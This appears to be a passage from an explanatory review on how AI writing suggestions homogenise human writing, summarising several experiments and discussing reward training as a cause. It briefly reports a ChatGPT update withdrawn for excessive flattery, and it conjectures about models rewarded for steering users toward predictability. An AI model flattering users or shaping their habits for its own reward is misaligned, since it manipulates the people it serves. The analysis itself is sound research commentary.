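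The stories written with AI ideas were also more alike. Doshi and Hauser converted each story into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They compared each story with the average of the others in its group, on a scale where 100 means identical. The average similarity was about 90 without AI, 0.87 points higher with one AI idea, and 0.72 points higher with up to five. These increases are larger than they look, because the scores of all the stories written without AI fell within a range of 8.1 points.

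Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma. Each writer gets a better story by using AI, but the collection becomes less varied. Writers therefore have a reason to adopt a tool that makes their work more alike, even if the tool gains nothing from the similarity.

In Padmakumar and He (2023), *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, 38 experienced writers produced 300 argumentative essays on ten topics. They wrote a third of the essays alone, a third with GPT-3 and a third with InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI had also trained on human feedback. With either model, writers had to request suggestions at least five times per essay but could reject them all. They accepted about 70% of the suggestions, and the models wrote about a third of the text.

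Padmakumar and He summarised each essay as a list of key points and measured how much the list's wording overlapped with that of lists from other essays on the same topic. The average overlap was 0.154 for essays written alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. The small increase with GPT-3 could be due to chance, but the increase with InstructGPT was statistically significant. Nearly all of that increase came from the text InstructGPT supplied. The parts people wrote themselves were no more alike than essays written alone, so the experiment provides no evidence that the writers had changed.

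### When writing becomes more alike but its author harder to identify

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States for *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024). Each person wrote about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, then wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks off. About half saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed. Common suggestions included pizza and sushi for the food topic and Christmas for the festival topic.

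AI suggestions accounted for about 53% of the text in the Indian participants' essays and 42% in the Americans'. The average similarity between an Indian and an American essay on the same topic rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it. Essays also became more alike within each country. The Indians' writing moved toward the Americans' natural style more than the Americans' writing moved toward the Indians', and grammar corrections did not explain this shift.

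The statistical test for the rise in similarity treats nearly 7,000 pairs of essays as separate observations, although only 118 people wrote the essays, so it makes the result look more certain than it is.

In a second test, which did not rely on comparing pairs, Agarwal and colleagues trained a simple program to tell from an essay which country its author came from. It was right 90.6% of the time for essays written without AI and 83.5% for those written with it. For the emails alone, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right for 55% of the people who wrote with AI.

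The suggestions made the essays more alike but made this fact about their authors harder to predict. Whether homogenization helps a predictor therefore depends on what it is trying to predict. A keyboard that forecasts the next word might benefit, while an advertiser trying to infer where someone lives would lose useful information.

### Ideas, wording and lasting effects

The effect also depends on which part of the work people give to the AI. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) asked native and non-native English speakers to write metaphors and explain them. Some worked alone, some received AI suggestions for both the metaphor and the explanation, and some came up with their own metaphor and received AI help only with the explanation. The table shows how close the metaphors were to the average of the other metaphors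 on the same topic.

| Condition | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI suggests the metaphor | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI helps only with the explanation | 0.426 | 0.409 |

The metaphors became clearly more alike only when AI suggested them. When Dong and Yakura included the explanations in the comparison, the texts became more alike whether AI suggested the metaphors or polished the prose. Polishing can make people's writing more similar in style without changing their ideas.

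*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) also found a narrower range of styles, in a larger collection of more than 880,000 texts. When language models polished or rewrote texts, the core content survived, but the variance in writing complexity fell by 21 to 50%.

*The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, by Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, proposes a different pattern, in which AI makes wording more varied but ideas more uniform. They tested this on personal statements from 372,793 college applicants. If they are right, a measure based only on vocabulary could make writing look more diverse even though its ideas have become more uniform.

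Reviews that combine experiments agree on the direction of the effect but not on its size. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) found a large drop in the diversity of ideas, 0.86 standard deviations, but from only six observations. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) used 61 measurements from 19 studies and found a small increase in similarity. The increase was larger when people solved a defined problem, such as improving public transport, than when they did very open tasks, such as listing uses for a paperclip.

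A few of those studies gave people a new task after they had stopped using AI, and their work still seemed more alike. De Rooij and Biskjaer called this evidence preliminary in an interview for Dolan (2026), *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*. A lasting effect would matter because a predictor gains more from influencing people when the influence carries over to their later choices.

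Assistants can also affect opinions. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) found this effect in people who wrote with a model that favoured one side of an issue. This doesn't show that their opinions became more predictable, since someone pushed toward the side they oppose can end up undecided.

### Suggestions as defaults

People's writing becomes more similar partly because accepting a suggestion takes less effort than thinking of an alternative. The top prediction from Arnold and colleagues' model matched the next word in existing captions 46% of the time. If a writer accepted that prediction one time in ten, whatever they had planned to write, and otherwise ignored it, the match rate would rise to about 51% without any improvement in the model. Retraining the model on the resulting captions would create the same kind of feedback loop as in recommenders.

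In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, writers ignored or rejected most suggestions, often within half a second and probably without reading them. They accepted 9% of the suggestions they saw in the first third of a task and 16% in the last third. Agarwal and colleagues think the suggestions may have become more useful as the model got more text to work with, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that people stopped thinking for themselves.

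A suggestion can also influence someone who does not copy it. Doshi and Hauser found that people with access to GPT-4's ideas wrote stories that were about 5% more similar to those ideas than stories by people without AI. An idea that arrives before the writer has one can set the story's direction, while a suggestion about wording comes after the direction has been chosen. This would explain why Dong and Yakura found that metaphors became more alike only when AI supplied them.

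### Many people using one model

When many people consult the same model, they draw on one source, so their work may vary less than if each had asked a different friend. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) describes research on "algorithmic monoculture", in which many people or organisations rely on one model and their decisions become correlated. The group can lose variety even if each person follows good advice.

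One experiment suggests that varying the AI's advice can help keep stories from becoming more alike. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) repeated a version of Doshi and Hauser's study with 97 writers, using ideas that the AI had generated while playing different characters. Stories written with AI were no more alike than those written without it. They were estimated to be slightly less alike, by 0.49 points with one idea and 0.36 with five. But with so few writers, the data are also compatible with an increase in similarity of up to about half a point.

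Dong and Yakura asked three AI models to play each participant in their experiment, based on background such as age, education and first language, and to write metaphors on the same topics. Every set of AI metaphors was still less varied than every set from people, including people whose metaphors AI had suggested. This does not contradict the story experiment, because varied advice might be enough to stop AI from narrowing people's work even if AI could not replace people as a source of varied work.

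### Models that give similar answers

Using several models would help only if their answers differed. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. In 79% of model-request pairs, the average similarity between the model's answers was above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means identical. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82.

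Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these numbers are hard to interpret because answers to the same question share a topic and a format. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, 20 to 32% still had a similarity above 0.8. The pairs in Jiang and colleagues' data passed that threshold two to three times as often, so a shared topic and format didn't explain all of the similarity. But without people's answers to the same requests, nobody can tell how unusual this similarity is.

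Schaeffer and colleagues also disputed the best-known example. Jiang and colleagues had described two main groups of metaphors for time, one comparing it to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues collected new answers from 15 models and found one dominant idea and many rare ones. Among answers that offered a single metaphor, 85% used a river, so two people who each received one of these answers at random would both get a river about 72% of the time. The example is no less repetitive after this correction, but the correction suggests an easier remedy. The models already produce the rare metaphors, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt made answers more varied.

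Dolan describes an experiment in which Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave verbal creativity tests to 102 people and 22 chatbots. Individual chatbots did about as well as the average person or slightly better, but the chatbots' answers were much more similar to one another than the people's were. Making the chatbots' choices more random led to nonsense.

Training on human feedback may be one reason for the sameness. A language model first learns to predict text, which includes learning how often people write different things. Developers then usually train it to give answers that people rate highly. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a metaphor about a river and 40% prefer one about a weaver. A model that always writes about a river would get a higher average rating than one that offers both in those proportions, so the training reduces variety as a side effect.

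Padmakumar and He's experiment fits this explanation. Writers used InstructGPT and GPT-3 about equally, but InstructGPT made essays more alike while GPT-3 had no clear effect. However, InstructGPT's earlier training also differed from GPT-3's, so feedback may not account for the whole difference.

None of these causes requires a predictor that gains from its influence. A model that developers never updated again could still make people's writing more alike, as long as people kept accepting its suggestions.

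### Autocomplete trained on accepted suggestions

The predictability incentive could arise if developers trained an autocomplete model on how people respond to its suggestions. A model rewarded for each accepted word would earn more reward by offering words that people will settle for, even if they would otherwise have written something else.

Arnold and colleagues write that keyboards usually rely on models trained on a wide range of text, and that some adapt to the author's past writing. This training keeps the incentive to influence writers hidden. But Cursor, the maker of a coding tool, said in 2025 that it was training its autocomplete model by reinforcement learning on whether programmers accepted its suggestions, and collecting new responses as it updated the model. Its training therefore takes into account how a suggestion immediately affects whether programmers accept it.

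The idea that this makes programmers more predictable is still conjecture. The model could learn to shape someone's habits over weeks only if the reward counted a suggestion's effect on later code. A model can also raise its acceptance rate by withholding suggestions when its confidence is low. Cursor reported that its new model made fewer suggestions and that programmers accepted a larger share of them.

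A model may influence writers less when it makes fewer suggestions. In Arnold and colleagues' experiment, people used 0.78 fewer predictable words per caption when the keyboard hid its less confident suggestions than when it always showed them. If a company rewarded its model for the total number of accepted words, that would favor making more suggestions, while rewarding the acceptance rate might favor making fewer.

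### Assistants that remember their users

An assistant that talks to the same person for months has more chances to benefit from changes in that person's habits. Many assistants now have memory, usually software that saves notes or past conversations and adds them to the model's input. Memory alone gives the model no incentive to change users, because saving a note does not reward the model for what the user does next.

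An assistant that remembers a user's choices could still make that user more predictable. Suppose a user accepts a cheerful opening for one email, and the assistant therefore offers the same opening next time. The user's emails could become more regular while remaining different from everyone else's. The experiments on similarity between people would not detect this.

For the assistant to learn to steer the user, developers would have to reward it for predicting the user's later behaviour and let that reward affect its earlier suggestions. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* trains an assistant to predict a user's reply but holds each draft fixed, so the reward doesn't affect the earlier suggestions. There is no public evidence that a company trains an assistant to make its users' later behaviour easier to predict.

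Companies do train on users' reactions. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had become too flattering, and said it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's reward. This rewards a model for getting users' approval, not for making them predictable.

### Reward models and the ratings they predict

Developers often train assistants with a reward model, which has its own loss and predicts how people would rate an answer. Its scores shape the assistant, which produces the answers that people rate next, so the reward model influences the ratings it will later have to predict.

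A reward model's predictions would be more accurate for answers that people agree about. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each pair of answers. If 13 of the 25 prefer the first answer, even the best forecast of one person's choice has an expected squared error of about 0.25. If 24 prefer it, the error is about 0.04. Jiang and colleagues found that reward models matched human ratings less well when people's preferences differed, even if the answers were of similar overall quality. An assistant that stopped giving divisive answers would therefore make its reward model look more accurate.

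Developers normally fit a reward model to ratings people have already given, so the model isn't rewarded for changing future ratings. They may repeat the process as new ratings come in. In 2022, Anthropic described updating both its reward model and its assistant this way about once a week. Such a loop could narrow the assistant's answers even if the reward model doesn't learn to influence people's ratings.

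Choosing between reward models could favor one that makes people's ratings easier to predict. Suppose a company trained a separate assistant with each of two reward models, collected ratings of each assistant's answers, and kept the reward model that better predicted the ratings of its own assistant. The winner might be the one whose assistant gave less divisive answers, since ratings of those answers would be easier to predict. Testing both reward models on the same ratings would remove this advantage. There is no public information on whether any company has selected reward models in the first way, so this is conjecture.

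Language models can also replace human raters as judges of answers. If training gave these judges a growing preference for predictable writing, assistants trained on their scores could become more predictable with each round. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that training after the initial text-prediction stage made a model's own writing more predictable but barely increased its preference for predictable writing when it acted as a judge.
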